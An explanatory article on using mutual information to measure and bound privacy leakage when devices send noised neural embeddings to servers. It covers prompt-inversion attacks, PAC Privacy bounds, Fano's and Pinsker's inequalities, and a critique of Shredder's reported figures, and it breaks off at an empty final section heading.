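# Mutual information as a measure of privacy leakage in noised neural representations

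## Noised representations, attackers and mutual information

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a representation made of one or more vectors of numbers. Many systems send these vectors to a remote server instead of the input, and anyone who reads them there can try to infer the input from them. A common defence is to add random noise to the vectors before sending them. Privacy researchers measure the remaining leakage using the mutual information between the input and the noised representation, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the input that comes from seeing the noised representation.

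### Sending embeddings instead of text

*Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences* (Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a user who asks a language model on somebody else's server for good restaurants nearby and includes a home address in the prompt. The model's first steps are simple enough to run on the user's own device. The device cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table. It can then add noise and send only the result. *BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) writes this as y = x + n for each token, where x is the clean embedding, n is the noise and y is what the server receives. The server runs the rest of the model on y.

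This is a shallow form of split inference, in which the user's device runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. *Shredder* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2019) allows a deeper split, keeping at least one computational layer of each image or text classifier on the device and adding noise to the resulting activations. For a model that generates text, Roberts and colleagues prefer to split at the embedding layer, because a deeper split forces the device and the server to exchange data for every new token.

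Without noise, sending embeddings amounts to sending the text. Every token has its own vector in the embedding table, so anyone with the table can look up the token for each vector. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, compare the embedding layer to a dictionary. Only a secret table would prevent this lookup, and the tables of open models are public.

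Each vector in a transformer's deeper layers mixes information from many tokens, but this does not make the prompt unrecoverable. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for text generators, two different prompts almost surely produce different final-token states. For any two prompts, the distance between their states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Random initialisation avoids a set with no volume with probability one, and gradient descent cannot move the weights onto it. Two prompts can still share a state if the model is deliberately built to allow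 it, for instance by rounding the activations or giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem comes with an algorithm that recovers tokens from left to right, using those already recovered and trying candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed state at that position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran it on 100 ten-token prompts with GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model. It recovered every prompt, taking about 0.65 seconds per token. Their own slower method recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts exactly. Both methods need the model's weights and the state at every position, but Luo and colleagues got over 90% accuracy with attackers who could query the system freely but did not have the weights of layers hosted by others.

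### What attackers want and what they know

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, sorted attacks on embeddings by their target. A reconstruction attack targets the input itself, exactly or approximately; theirs recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words from popular sentence embeddings. Attribute inference targets one property of the input, such as its author. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, they could identify the author among hundreds 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods did. Membership inference tests whether a record was in the model's training data, and their attack did only about 30% better than random guessing.

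Membership inference doesn't quite fit the restaurant example, because the secret belongs to whoever supplied the training data, not to the user typing the prompt. The mutual information between the prompt and its noised embeddings is irrelevant to membership inference. Covering membership requires treating the training set as the input and whatever the attacker sees of the trained model as the output.

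*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) describes all of these attacks as one game. A user draws data X from a distribution and sends the output of some mechanism applied to X. The attacker returns a guess, and a yes-or-no criterion decides whether the guess succeeds. The criterion might require the exact prompt, a vector within some distance of the true one, the right author, or the right answer about who was in a dataset. The prior success rate is the best attacker's chance of meeting the criterion before seeing the output, and the posterior success rate is an attacker's chance after seeing it. Privacy loss is the gap between the two rates. If X is a public constant, the attacker can always guess it, but both rates are 1, so no privacy is lost.

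For a single token, Roberts and colleagues set the prior success rate to 1/N, where N is the number of embeddings in the table. Meta's open Llama 3.2 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the rate is about 8 in a million. This is surely too low for real text. An attacker who guesses "the" or a comma every time will be right a few times in a hundred, and one who can guess from context will do much better.

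Analyses usually assume an attacker who follows the protocol and only reads and computes, but has unlimited computing power and knows the embedding table, the distribution of inputs and how the noise is generated. The attacker doesn't know the prompt or the particular noise drawn. Mireshghallah and colleagues assume an unbounded cloud provider that knows the layers on the user's device. Balsa (2023), in *Privacy engineering through obfuscation*, lets the attacker simulate the privacy tool at will and work out the probability of each output given each input. Practical attacks often assume less knowledge. Kale and colleagues' attacker has the embedding table but doesn't know how the noise is generated, and has to estimate the noise while decoding.

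Balsa separates measures of what a mechanism leaks from measures of what a given attacker retrieves. The failure rate of the nearest-neighbour attack, which guesses the token whose clean embedding lies closest to the noised one, measures retrieval, and a better attack can make it obsolete. Mutual information measures leakage, since it depends on the joint distribution of inputs and outputs and not on any particular attacker. Its drawback is that it is expressed in bits, and relating bits to an attacker's success rate requires a theorem.

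### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference:

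I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

A toy version of the restaurant prompt shows the arithmetic. The prompt names one of four equally likely cities: Seattle, Tacoma, Austin or Dallas. Instead of a noised vector, the server receives a city name that is correct 70% of the time and is each of the three wrong cities 10% of the time.

| Quantity | Bits | Nats |
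|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the city, H(X) | 2.000 | 1.386 |
| Uncertainty left after the server's reading, H(X\|Y) | 1.357 | 0.940 |
| Mutual information, I(X;Y) | 0.643 | 0.446 |

The server's best attack is to guess that the value it receives is the true one. This raises its success rate from 25% to 70%, even though less than a third of the entropy has leaked.

Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely, so one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 has an entropy of at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits, or 11.76 nats. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the input, so an estimate above 11.76 nats for a single token is either wrong or covers more than that token. The limit for a prompt of T tokens is T times 11.76 nats, though ordinary language has far lower entropy because each word makes some next words more likely than others.

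Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also compute it from the output's side, as Roberts and colleagues do:

I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X).

Here h denotes differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables, which uses a density instead of probabilities and an integral instead of a sum. This form suits noised embeddings because, once the input is fixed, the only randomness left in the output is the noise, so h(Y|X) follows directly from the noise distribution. The term h(Y) is hard to compute because it depends on how all the noised embeddings spread out and overlap in a space of thousands of dimensions.

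### Why the measure needs noise

If Y is a one-to-one function of X, seeing Y removes all uncertainty about X. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the mutual information of a variable with itself is its entropy if the variable is discrete, and infinite otherwise. The mutual information between a token and its clean embedding is therefore the token's full entropy, even if the vectors in the table differ only in the sixth decimal place.

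*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) showed that an earlier line of research had misread its measurements. Several groups had plotted the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers and seen it rise and fall during training. The networks were deterministic and had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats throughout training. The plotted values changed because the researchers had rounded activations into bins, so the plots tracked how tightly the representations clustered. With fine enough bins, the curves settled at 8.3 nats.

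Adding noise makes the distances between representations meaningful. Each input produces a cloud of possible outputs, and where two clouds overlap, the observer can't be sure which input was the source. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) similarly links lower mutual information to greater overlap between the Gaussian clouds around different data points.

Mireshghallah and colleagues reported that their noise cut the mutual information between the input and the transmitted data by 74.70% compared with normal execution, averaged over six networks. This figure may reflect the estimator as much as the defence, because normal execution is deterministic. If one treats pixel values as continuous, the true baseline is infinite and a percentage reduction from it is meaningless. If one treats them as discrete, the baseline is finite, but the estimate may not have been close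 to it.

With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the simplest case has an exact answer. Let X be a single Gaussian number with variance σ²ₓ, and let the noise be an independent Gaussian with variance σ²ₙ. A Gaussian of variance σ² has differential entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), and the output's variance is the sum σ²ₓ + σ²ₙ. Subtracting the noise's entropy from the output's leaves

I = ½ ln(1 + σ²ₓ/σ²ₙ) nats.

The fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio. When signal and noise have equal variance, the mutual information is 0.35 nats, or half a bit. When the noise has 100 times the variance of the signal, it is 0.005 nats. As the noise approaches zero, the mutual information grows without limit, which matches the infinite value for a noiseless continuous variable.

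That 0.005 is for a single coordinate, and the GPT-2 embeddings that Luo and colleagues describe have 1,280. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 to 100, together they would carry about 6.4 nats, more than half of what a token can hold. Anyone quoting a low figure should say whether it covers one coordinate or the whole vector.

### Processing the output adds no information

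Most of the appeal of mutual information as a privacy measure rests on the data-processing inequality: no computation on the output can add information about the input. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y (written X → Y → Z), then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Z can be anything the server computes from the noised embeddings, such as the activations of its own layers, the result of a nearest-neighbour search or a guess at the whole prompt. However much computing power the server has, Z can't contain more information about the input than the noised embeddings do.

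The inequality also applies to attributes of the input, so the same limit covers attribute inference. In the toy example, suppose the attacker wants to learn only the state, Washington or Texas. The scrambled reading indicates the right state 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The mutual information between the state and the reading is 0.28 bits, well below the 0.64 bits for the city.

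Mutual information limits what an attacker can learn only if Y includes everything the attacker sees. An attacker on the restaurant prompt sees the noised embeddings of all the tokens, and the neighbours of a street name contain clues to it. The mutual information between one token and its own noised vector therefore does not limit an attack that reads the whole sequence, as Kale and colleagues' attack does with the help of a language model. Outside knowledge also matters. If the toy server already knows that the user lives in Texas, it names the right city 80% of the time instead of 70%, though its prior success rate also rises from 25% to 50%.

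An attacker can also learn more than the single-message figure by seeing the same prompt more than once. Mireshghallah and colleagues put no limit on how many queries the cloud observes, and a second noised copy of a prompt is a new observation rather than a computation on the first. Two independent readings of the city carry 1.05 bits, up from 0.64 for one. The best single guess is still right only 70% of the time, because when the two readings disagree, the attacker can do no better than pick one of them.

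## The case for mutual information as a limit on every attack

The main argument for measuring leakage with mutual information is that it limits every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Together with the prior success rate, it bounds any attacker's posterior success rate, whatever the attacker wants to learn. Xiao and Devadas built PAC Privacy on this bound, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

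### Deriving the ceiling

The proof uses a second way of writing mutual information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln(P(z)/Q(z)).

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of input and output and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

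I(X;Y) = D(P_XY ‖ P_X × P_Y).

The data-processing inequality for mutual information follows from a similar inequality for divergence. If we run the same procedure on samples from two distributions, P and Q, the divergence between the two distributions of results can't be larger than the divergence between P and Q.

The argument compares two versions of an attack. In the real version, the attacker receives Y, the noised representation of the user's input X, and makes a guess, which a referee checks against X. In the decoy version, the attacker receives the noised representation of an independently drawn input, but the referee still checks the guess against X.

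1. The pair (X, Y) follows the joint distribution in the real version and the unrelated one in the decoy version, so the divergence between the two versions is I(X;Y).
2. The attacker's computation and the referee's check together make up one procedure, which takes in the pair and returns yes or no.
3. The answer is yes with probability p in the real version, where p is the posterior success rate, and with probability r in the decoy version. By the data-processing inequality, d(p‖r) ≤ I(X;Y), where d(p‖r) = p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−r)) is the divergence between two biased coins.
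4. The decoy attacker is guessing blind, so r is at most q, the prior success rate. If the real attack does at least as well as blind guessing, then r ≤ q ≤ p, and replacing r with q brings the two coins closer together and can only shrink the divergence.

The result is

d(p‖q) ≤ I(X;Y).

The left side grows as p rises above q, so an upper limit on I also limits p. The proof assumes nothing about the attacker's method or computing power, the kind of noise, or what counts as success. A better attack may bring p closer to the limit but can't push it past. The same value of I covers every target, since only q changes from one target to another.

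In the four-city example, the server reaches this bound. Its reading carried 0.446 nats, and the prior success rate was 25%. Solving d(p‖0.25) = 0.446 gives p = 70%, which is the server's success rate when it guesses the city its reading indicates. No lower bound could therefore hold in general for that prior and that much information.

For other targets the ceiling can be loose. If the attacker only wants the state, the prior is 50% and the same 0.446 nats gives a ceiling of 93% on the success rate, although the best possible attack gets 80%. The ceiling is higher because it has to hold for every target with a 50% prior, including ones that the reading might reveal more accurately. Anyone worried about one attribute can instead calculate the mutual information between that attribute and the output. For the state it is 0.19 nats, which lowers the ceiling to 80%.

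### Turning nats into success rates

For yes-or-no secrets with a 50% prior, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) calculated in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that 0.25 nats of mutual information limits an attacker's success rate to 83.78%, and 2⁻¹⁰ nats (about 0.001) limits it to 52.21%. In *Private Linear Regression with Differential Privacy and PAC Privacy*, Yang (2024) instead calculated how much mutual information a chosen limit allows. A 55% limit allows 0.005 nats, 75% allows 0.131 and 95% allows 0.495. The limit reaches 100% at ln 2 (0.693) nats, because that is all the information such a secret contains.

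A token is much harder to guess without seeing the noised representation. The figures below come from solving the inequality, not from a publication. They assume that all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely and that only the exact token counts as a success.

| Success rate on one token | Mutual information needed (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 5.2 |
| 90% | 10.3 |
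| 100% | 11.76 |

An attacker who correctly identifies one token in ten must receive at least 0.85 nats per token on average, and a defence that provably leaks less than 0.06 nats per token keeps every attacker's accuracy below 1%. The leakage bound has to be proven because an underestimate of the mutual information gives a limit on accuracy that is too low.

The equal-likelihood assumption makes the defence look stronger than it is. The next table, calculated the same way, shows how the ceiling changes as the prior rises, for three amounts of leakage.

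| Prior success rate | Ceiling at 0.01 nat | Ceiling at 0.1 nat | Ceiling at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128,256 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8% | 36% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 57% | 72% | 100% |

One nat limits an attacker fairly strictly if they start with no information, but it doesn't limit one who already has even odds of guessing correctly. Real prompts belong in the lower rows more often than in the first, because common tokens and context make many of their tokens easy to guess.

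Xiao and Devadas handle this kind of side knowledge by conditioning both sides of the inequality on it; conditioning only one side would give a wrong answer. The prior becomes the best success rate for someone who has the context but not the output, and the mutual information measures what the output adds to the context.

The ceilings in the table can also be expressed as multiples of the prior. With 0.1 nat, the ceiling for a uniform token is nearly 2,000 times the prior, while for a yes-or-no secret it is less than one and a half times the prior. Whether the token's ceiling of 1.5% counts as safe depends on whether one compares it with 100% or with the prior of 8 in a million.

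### Fano's and Pinsker's inequalities

Papers often quote one of two older results in place of d(p‖q) ≤ I. Fano's inequality applies when the attacker must name one of N possible values exactly. If e = 1 − p is the error rate, then

H(X|Y) ≤ H₂(e) + e ln(N − 1),

where H₂(e) = −e ln e − (1−e) ln(1−e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The right side is the most uncertainty that can remain about X once the guess is made. Someone who knows the guess still has to find out whether it is right, which accounts for H₂(e), and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 values is correct.

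When all N values are equally likely, H(X|Y) equals ln N − I(X;Y), and rearranging Fano's inequality gives exactly d(p‖1/N) ≤ I(X;Y). Fano's version is more useful when the values are not equally likely and one knows the entropy of the input but not the chance that the best blind guess is correct. It does not help with approximate reconstruction, where many guesses can count as correct.

A common shortcut replaces H₂(e) with its maximum, ln 2, and N − 1 with N:

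p ≤ (I + ln 2)/ln N.

For a uniform token and 5.2 nats, this gives 50%, the same as the full inequality. It is close to useless for small leaks. It allows 5.9% even with zero leakage, and 6.4% at 0.06 nats, where the true ceiling is 1%.

Pinsker's inequality gives the simplest form, which Xiao and Devadas state as a corollary:

p − q ≤ √(I/2).

Pinsker's form works well when the attacker starts near even odds. For 2⁻¹⁰ nat it gives 52.21%, matching the exact calculation to two decimal places, and for 0.25 nat it gives 85.4% instead of 83.78%. It also makes it easy to see that halving the attacker's advantage requires cutting the information to a quarter. For rare secrets, the bound is far too loose. At 0.06 nats, its limit on an attacker's chance of recovering a uniform token is more than 17%, while the true ceiling is 1%. Pinsker's form therefore suits membership inference, and the full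 inequality or Fano's suits token recovery.

### PAC Privacy

Xiao and Devadas defined privacy as a limit on an attacker's success. Their definition uses a distribution D for the input, a success criterion ρ and a failure probability δ. A mechanism is (δ, ρ, D)-PAC private if, when the input comes from D, no attacker who sees the output can satisfy ρ with probability 1 − δ or more. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework for proving that an algorithm can learn from data. In PAC privacy, the attacker is the learner, and the aim is to prove that learning fails.

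Xiao and Devadas use mutual information to prove that a mechanism satisfies the definition, but it is not part of the definition. They object to using mutual information by itself as a leakage measure, because a number of nats has no direct meaning for the person whose data is at risk. The same proof works with a family of other divergences, but they mostly use mutual information because information theorists have studied it thoroughly and it has convenient rules for combining several outputs.

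The definition assumes the usual unbounded attacker, who knows both D and the mechanism. If the user's picture comes from a pool of cat images and the attacker thinks it might be a cat or a dog, the real attack is harder than the calculation assumes. The limit stays the same, so it errs on the safe side by overstating what this attacker can do.

Numerical distance from the truth is a sensible criterion for ages or incomes. For images and text, Xiao and Devadas warn that distance may miss leaks of meaning, and they prefer to ask whether the attacker can identify the item or tell that it was in the dataset.

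A limit on the information leaked about a whole dataset can also imply a tighter limit for each record. In an example from Xiao and Devadas, each record is one of 100 equally likely values, and the output carries at most 1 nat about the entire dataset. The basic inequality caps an attacker's chance of guessing any one record at 36%. With ten records the cap drops to 17%, and with fifty to 6%, because the records share the one nat. This tighter cap requires records drawn independently from the same distribution and a mechanism that ignores their order. The tokens of a prompt satisfy neither condition, though a limit on the whole prompt still limits the total information about its tokens.

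Differential privacy, the most widely used formal standard, requires that changing one person's record change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. This must hold for every possible dataset, so the definition does not average over a distribution of inputs. A differentially private mechanism also has limited mutual information, so a small enough ε implies a PAC Privacy guarantee, but a PAC Privacy guarantee does not generally imply differential privacy.

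In Yang's conversion, capping membership inference success at 75% takes either a differential privacy ε of about 1.10 or a mutual information budget of 0.131 nats. The guarantees still differ, because differential privacy's holds for any dataset, while mutual information's holds only for datasets drawn as assumed.

The assumption about the input distribution can greatly reduce the noise needed. Xiao and Devadas considered publishing the average of a random half of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. To keep the leakage below 1 nat, they needed noise with an expected length of 0.28. A worst-case analysis required 17.7, or 63 times as much, because it had to allow for arbitrary arrays of pixels, which vary far more than real photographs.

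Mutual information can only be used this way if someone knows the data's distribution, or can at least sample from it. Xiao and Devadas concede that their method does not apply otherwise. They usually meet this requirement by choosing a random subset of a fixed pool of records, so the data owner knows the distribution exactly. A person typing a prompt cannot randomize it in the same way, because the prompt has to be the one they want answered.

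### Several noisy copies of one input

The ceiling rises if the device sends the same embedding n times with fresh Gaussian noise each time, because the attacker can average the copies. Averaging keeps the signal and divides the variance of the noise by n, so for one coordinate the n copies together carry up to

½ ln(1 + n × signal-to-noise ratio) nats.

The figure is exact when the signal is Gaussian. For any other signal with the same variance, it is an upper limit, which follows from the general bound that Xiao and Devadas prove for Gaussian noise.

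With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 to 100, one copy carries 0.005 nats, a hundred copies together carry 0.35 nats, and ten thousand carry 2.3 nats. The total grows almost in proportion to the number of copies at first, then slows once the copies mostly repeat each other.

The slowdown starts too late to protect a long vector. For the earlier embedding of 1,280 coordinates with the same ratio, and a token that is uniform over the vocabulary, the 6.4 nats in one copy limit an attacker's success rate to 60%. The limit for two copies is 12.7 nats, which is more than the 11.76 nats in the token, so the calculation no longer rules out recovering the token every time. A chat program would supply such copies if it resent the whole conversation with each new message and added new noise each time. Resending the old noised vectors unchanged would reveal nothing new about the earlier messages.

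For different outputs about one input, the simplest accounting is to add up the nats. Xiao and Devadas say that this can fail even when each output uses independent noise, but for queries fixed in advance it gives a valid upper limit. Given the input, the two outputs are then independent, and

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂) − I(Y₁;Y₂).

The last term is never negative, so the total is at most the sum. In the city example, two readings together carry 1.05 bits, while their separate values add up to 1.29.

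When the noise is correlated across messages, their total leakage can exceed the sum of their individual leakages. If a device sends x + n and then x − n, each message may reveal little, but their average is exactly x.

### When the attacker chooses the next query

Addition also fails when the attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answers, as is normal for a model behind a public interface. Suppose a company trained its model on one of 128 equally likely subsets of the data, and the secret is which one. The company adds just enough noise to keep each answer's leakage below some budget, but it calculates that leakage for someone who has seen no answers yet.

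In an extreme case, earlier answers have narrowed the field to two subsets. The attacker then looks for a yes-or-no query to which one of the two gives a different answer from the other 127 subsets. The company puts the chance of that answer at 1 in 128, so it adds only enough noise to hide a variance of about 0.0078. But the attacker has only two subsets left to tell apart, so both answers are equally likely and the variance is 0.25, about 32 times what the noise was meant to hide.

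The chain rule for mutual information identifies the quantity that needs limiting:

I(S;R₁,R₂) = I(S;R₁) + I(S;R₂|R₁),

where S is the secret and R₁ and R₂ are the answers. With fixed queries and independent noise, the second term is at most I(S;R₂). With adaptive queries it can be larger. According to Zhu and colleagues, the existing remedy left two bad choices. The data owner could add enough noise to cover any belief an attacker might hold, which gave up most of the advantage over differential privacy, or could accept a limit that grew with the square of the number of queries.

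Zhu and colleagues instead have the data owner track what an ideal attacker would believe. The owner starts with equal probabilities for all the subsets and updates them by Bayes' rule after each answer. The owner uses the current probabilities to set the noise for the next answer, so that the information gained from that answer, given everything before it, stays within its budget b. By the chain rule, T answers then leak at most bT. This bound holds however the attacker chooses queries, provided that the attacker knows nothing about the secret beyond its distribution and the answers so far.

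The test on CIFAR-10 used 128 overlapping subsets of the 50,000 training images, with every image in exactly 64 of them, and trained a model on each subset. One subset, picked at random, was the secret. Each image therefore had exactly a 50% chance of being in it, which was the prior for membership inference. For each query, the system took the class predicted by the model trained on the secret subset, added noise based on how much the 128 models disagreed, and released the class with the highest resulting score.

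With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query, the predictions were 87.79% accurate. The total leakage after a million queries was at most 0.00023 nats, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.08%. The same model without noise was 95.80% accurate, and a model trained on all the images reached 97.37%.

The predictions remain usable under such a tiny budget because the 128 models usually agree. When they all give the same answer, that answer contains no information about which model is real, so it needs no noise. Zhu and colleagues also tested a differentially private alternative that combines the votes of models trained on separate pieces of the data. That method could not use agreement to reduce its noise in the same way, and with enough queries its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

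### From classification to generated text

In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the method to language models in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. Text generation is adaptive because each released token becomes part of the next query. They showed that the linear rule still applies, with T counting tokens, so a response of a few hundred words uses hundreds of per-token budgets.

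They fine-tuned 128 versions of GPT-2-small on overlapping subsets of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. At each step, a public model proposes 200 candidate tokens and every version votes for one. The system adds noise based on how much the votes differ, then releases the winning token. In a test where each version voted for its highest-probability token, all 128 chose the same one at 83.4% of positions.

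At 2⁻³² nats per token, the system kept 74% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. It predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model fine-tuned on all the articles without protection. The ceiling on membership inference after a million tokens was again 51.08%, because it depends only on the prior and the total budget.

Because there were only 128 possible secrets, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could also estimate the actual leakage by measuring how uncertain an ideal observer remained at the end. It was about 17% of the amount counted in the accounting. A likely reason for the gap is that the accounting counts the full budget for every token, including those on which all the versions agree.

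The secret in all of these experiments is the choice of training data. The user's prompt is not protected, and the server in both systems reads it in full. The inequality also applies when X is the prompt, but the results don't carry over. So little noise was enough because a prediction can be useful while hardly depending on which half of the data trained the model, whereas an embedding is useful to a server only if it depends on the prompt. Tracking probabilities is also harder for prompts. A data owner can list 128 subsets and update a probability for each, but nobody can do that for every possible prompt. Zhu and colleagues leave secrets with too many possible values to list for future work.

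A further experiment by Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani shows how much the guarantee depends on the choice of X. They planted a distinctive piece of text in the data and forced only the versions whose subsets contained the text to reproduce it. At a strict enough budget, an attacker could not tell whether the real version was one of them. The system still produced the planted text, at about the same rate whether or not the real version had memorised it. The guarantee held because the output revealed almost nothing about which subset was real, but it would not have stopped the system from disclosing a person's medical history if that had been the planted text.

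### High mutual information without a successful attack

The inequality proves that attacks must fail when mutual information is low, but it does not prove that any attack succeeds when mutual information is high. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a million queries, Zhu and colleagues compared their upper bounds on attack success with the performance of a membership inference attack that knew everything except which subset was real and made the best possible decision from the answers.

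| Budget per query (nats) | Total budget (nats) | Ceiling | Measured attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² | 244 | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 15.3 | 100% | 64.9% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0.95 | 100% | 52.5% |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 0.06 | 67.1% | 50.5% |
| 2⁻³² | 0.00023 | 51.1% | 49.9% |

At 2⁻²⁰ nats per query the theorem guarantees no protection, but the attack succeeded only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacker's queries, which were randomly chosen training images rather than the most revealing ones possible. Some of the gap probably also comes from the accounting, if it overestimates leakage for classification as it does for text generation. The experiment can't separate the two causes, so it would be unsafe to promise that attacks will do no better than 52.5%.

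The ceiling can be higher than the success rate of the best possible attack, even when the mutual information is exact. Two readings of the city carry 0.73 nats, which raises the ceiling from 70% to 82%, but the best attack stays at 70% because the second reading only helps the attacker judge how far to trust the first.

Limits on an attacker's computing power can widen the gap further. For example, an attacker with unlimited time could recover the original from a message encrypted with a public key, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. The message is still safe in practice as long as nobody can break the code. Someone who assumes such limits may therefore reject a good defence by looking only at its mutual information.

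A low limit on p also does not protect every user equally, because p is an average over inputs and noise. An attack can stay under the limit and still recover a few unusual inputs every time.

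## The case for mutual information as a guide when training the noise

Proving a limit on how well attacks can work requires a proven upper bound on mutual information, which engineers who build split-inference systems rarely have. They argue for a more modest use of mutual information, as a guide when training the noise. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes needs only a little of the information in each photograph, so the device can add a lot of noise before the server's accuracy drops, as long as the noise falls where the task can tolerate it. Training can determine where that is. For this purpose, the engineers need only an estimate that falls when leakage falls, even if its value is wrong. The risk is that training may lower the estimate without lowering the leakage.

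### How Shredder learns its noise

Mireshghallah and colleagues presented the first full version of this approach, Shredder, at a conference in 2020. They start from a trained network and cut it at the layer where the combined load of computation and communication is lowest, but never at the input. They freeze the network's weights and train only a noise tensor, an array with one number for each activation at the cut. Each training step adds the tensor to the activations, runs the server's layers on the result and adjusts the tensor by gradient descent. Training the noise for AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, took a tenth of one pass through the training data.

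The loss that training minimises is

cross-entropy − α Σ |nᵢ|,

where the nᵢ are the elements of the noise tensor. Cross-entropy penalises wrong classifications, the second term rewards large noise, and α sets the balance. Mireshghallah and colleagues would have preferred to use mutual information in the second term, but computing it at every step was too expensive. They used the signal-to-noise ratio as a proxy, defined as the mean squared activation divided by the variance of the noise. The activations stay the same throughout training, so only the noise matters. Its elements start out scattered around zero, and the reward pushes the positive ones up and the negative ones down, which increases their variance. On AlexNet, training for accuracy alone shrank the noise. With the reward, the noise grew and then levelled off.

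This proxy is flawed because the variance in Shredder's loss measures how much the elements of one fixed tensor differ from each other, whereas the noise variance in the Gaussian formula ½ ln(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) measures how unpredictable the noise is. Adding the same tensor to every input hides nothing from someone who knows the tensor, however large its elements are.

Randomness enters only after training. Mireshghallah and colleagues repeat the process until they have 20 tensors that keep the accuracy acceptable. They fit a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, to the values in each tensor. They store only the distribution's two parameters and the order of the elements, meaning which position held the largest value, which the second largest and so on. For each query, the device picks one of the 20 distributions at random, draws new values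 from it, arranges them in the saved order and adds them to the activations.

### Percentage drops and absolute levels

After training, Mireshghallah and colleagues used off-the-shelf software to estimate the mutual information between inputs and activations, with and without the noise. The last column below, added here, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, which is the most information a class label can contain.

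| Network | Without noise (bits) | With noise (bits) | Reported reduction | Most a label can contain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | 301.84 | 18.9 | 93.74% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 236.34 | 90.2 | 61.83% | 3.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 19.2 | 7.1 | 64.58% | 3.3 |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | 12,661.51 | 4,439.0 | 64.94% | 10.0 |
| VGG-16 (gender from faces) | 28,732.21 | 7,268.7 | 74.70% | 1.0 |
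| 20Newsgroups (news topics) | 27.8 | 7.8 | 72.95% | 4.3 |

The average accuracy loss was 1.58 percentage points. The six reductions average about 72%, not the 74.70% that Mireshghallah and colleagues report, which is the figure for VGG-16 alone.

The reductions are a poor guide to how much an attacker can still learn. LeNet has the largest reduction but still sends 18.9 bits, and identifying one of the 10,000 images in its test set takes only log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits if all are equally likely. So even if the estimate is exact, it doesn't rule out an attacker who identifies the image every time. SVHN's reduction is much smaller, but its remaining 7.1 bits would limit an attacker to 61% success at the same task.

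The comparison with 10,000 images also raises doubts about the estimates. If the test images were the only possible inputs, mutual information could not exceed 13.3 bits, so both LeNet figures would be impossible. The figures make sense only if the test set is a sample from a much larger population of handwritten digits. There, 18.9 bits would be enough to tell apart about 490,000 equally likely images.

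Mireshghallah and colleagues support the engineers' argument with plots of information removed against accuracy lost. The curves rise steeply at first, because a lot of information can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy, and then flatten. They conclude that once the excess has gone, most of what remains is needed for classification. Their own table makes this hard to believe. A label from AlexNet contains at most 10 bits, yet the noised activations carry more than 4,000. VGG-16's carry over 7,000, also to produce a single label. The server's fixed layers may well need more information than the label contains, but hardly hundreds or thousands of times more. Either most of the excess is still there or the estimates are badly wrong, and estimating mutual information from samples in thousands of dimensions is known to be difficult.

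### Total information and the secret that matters

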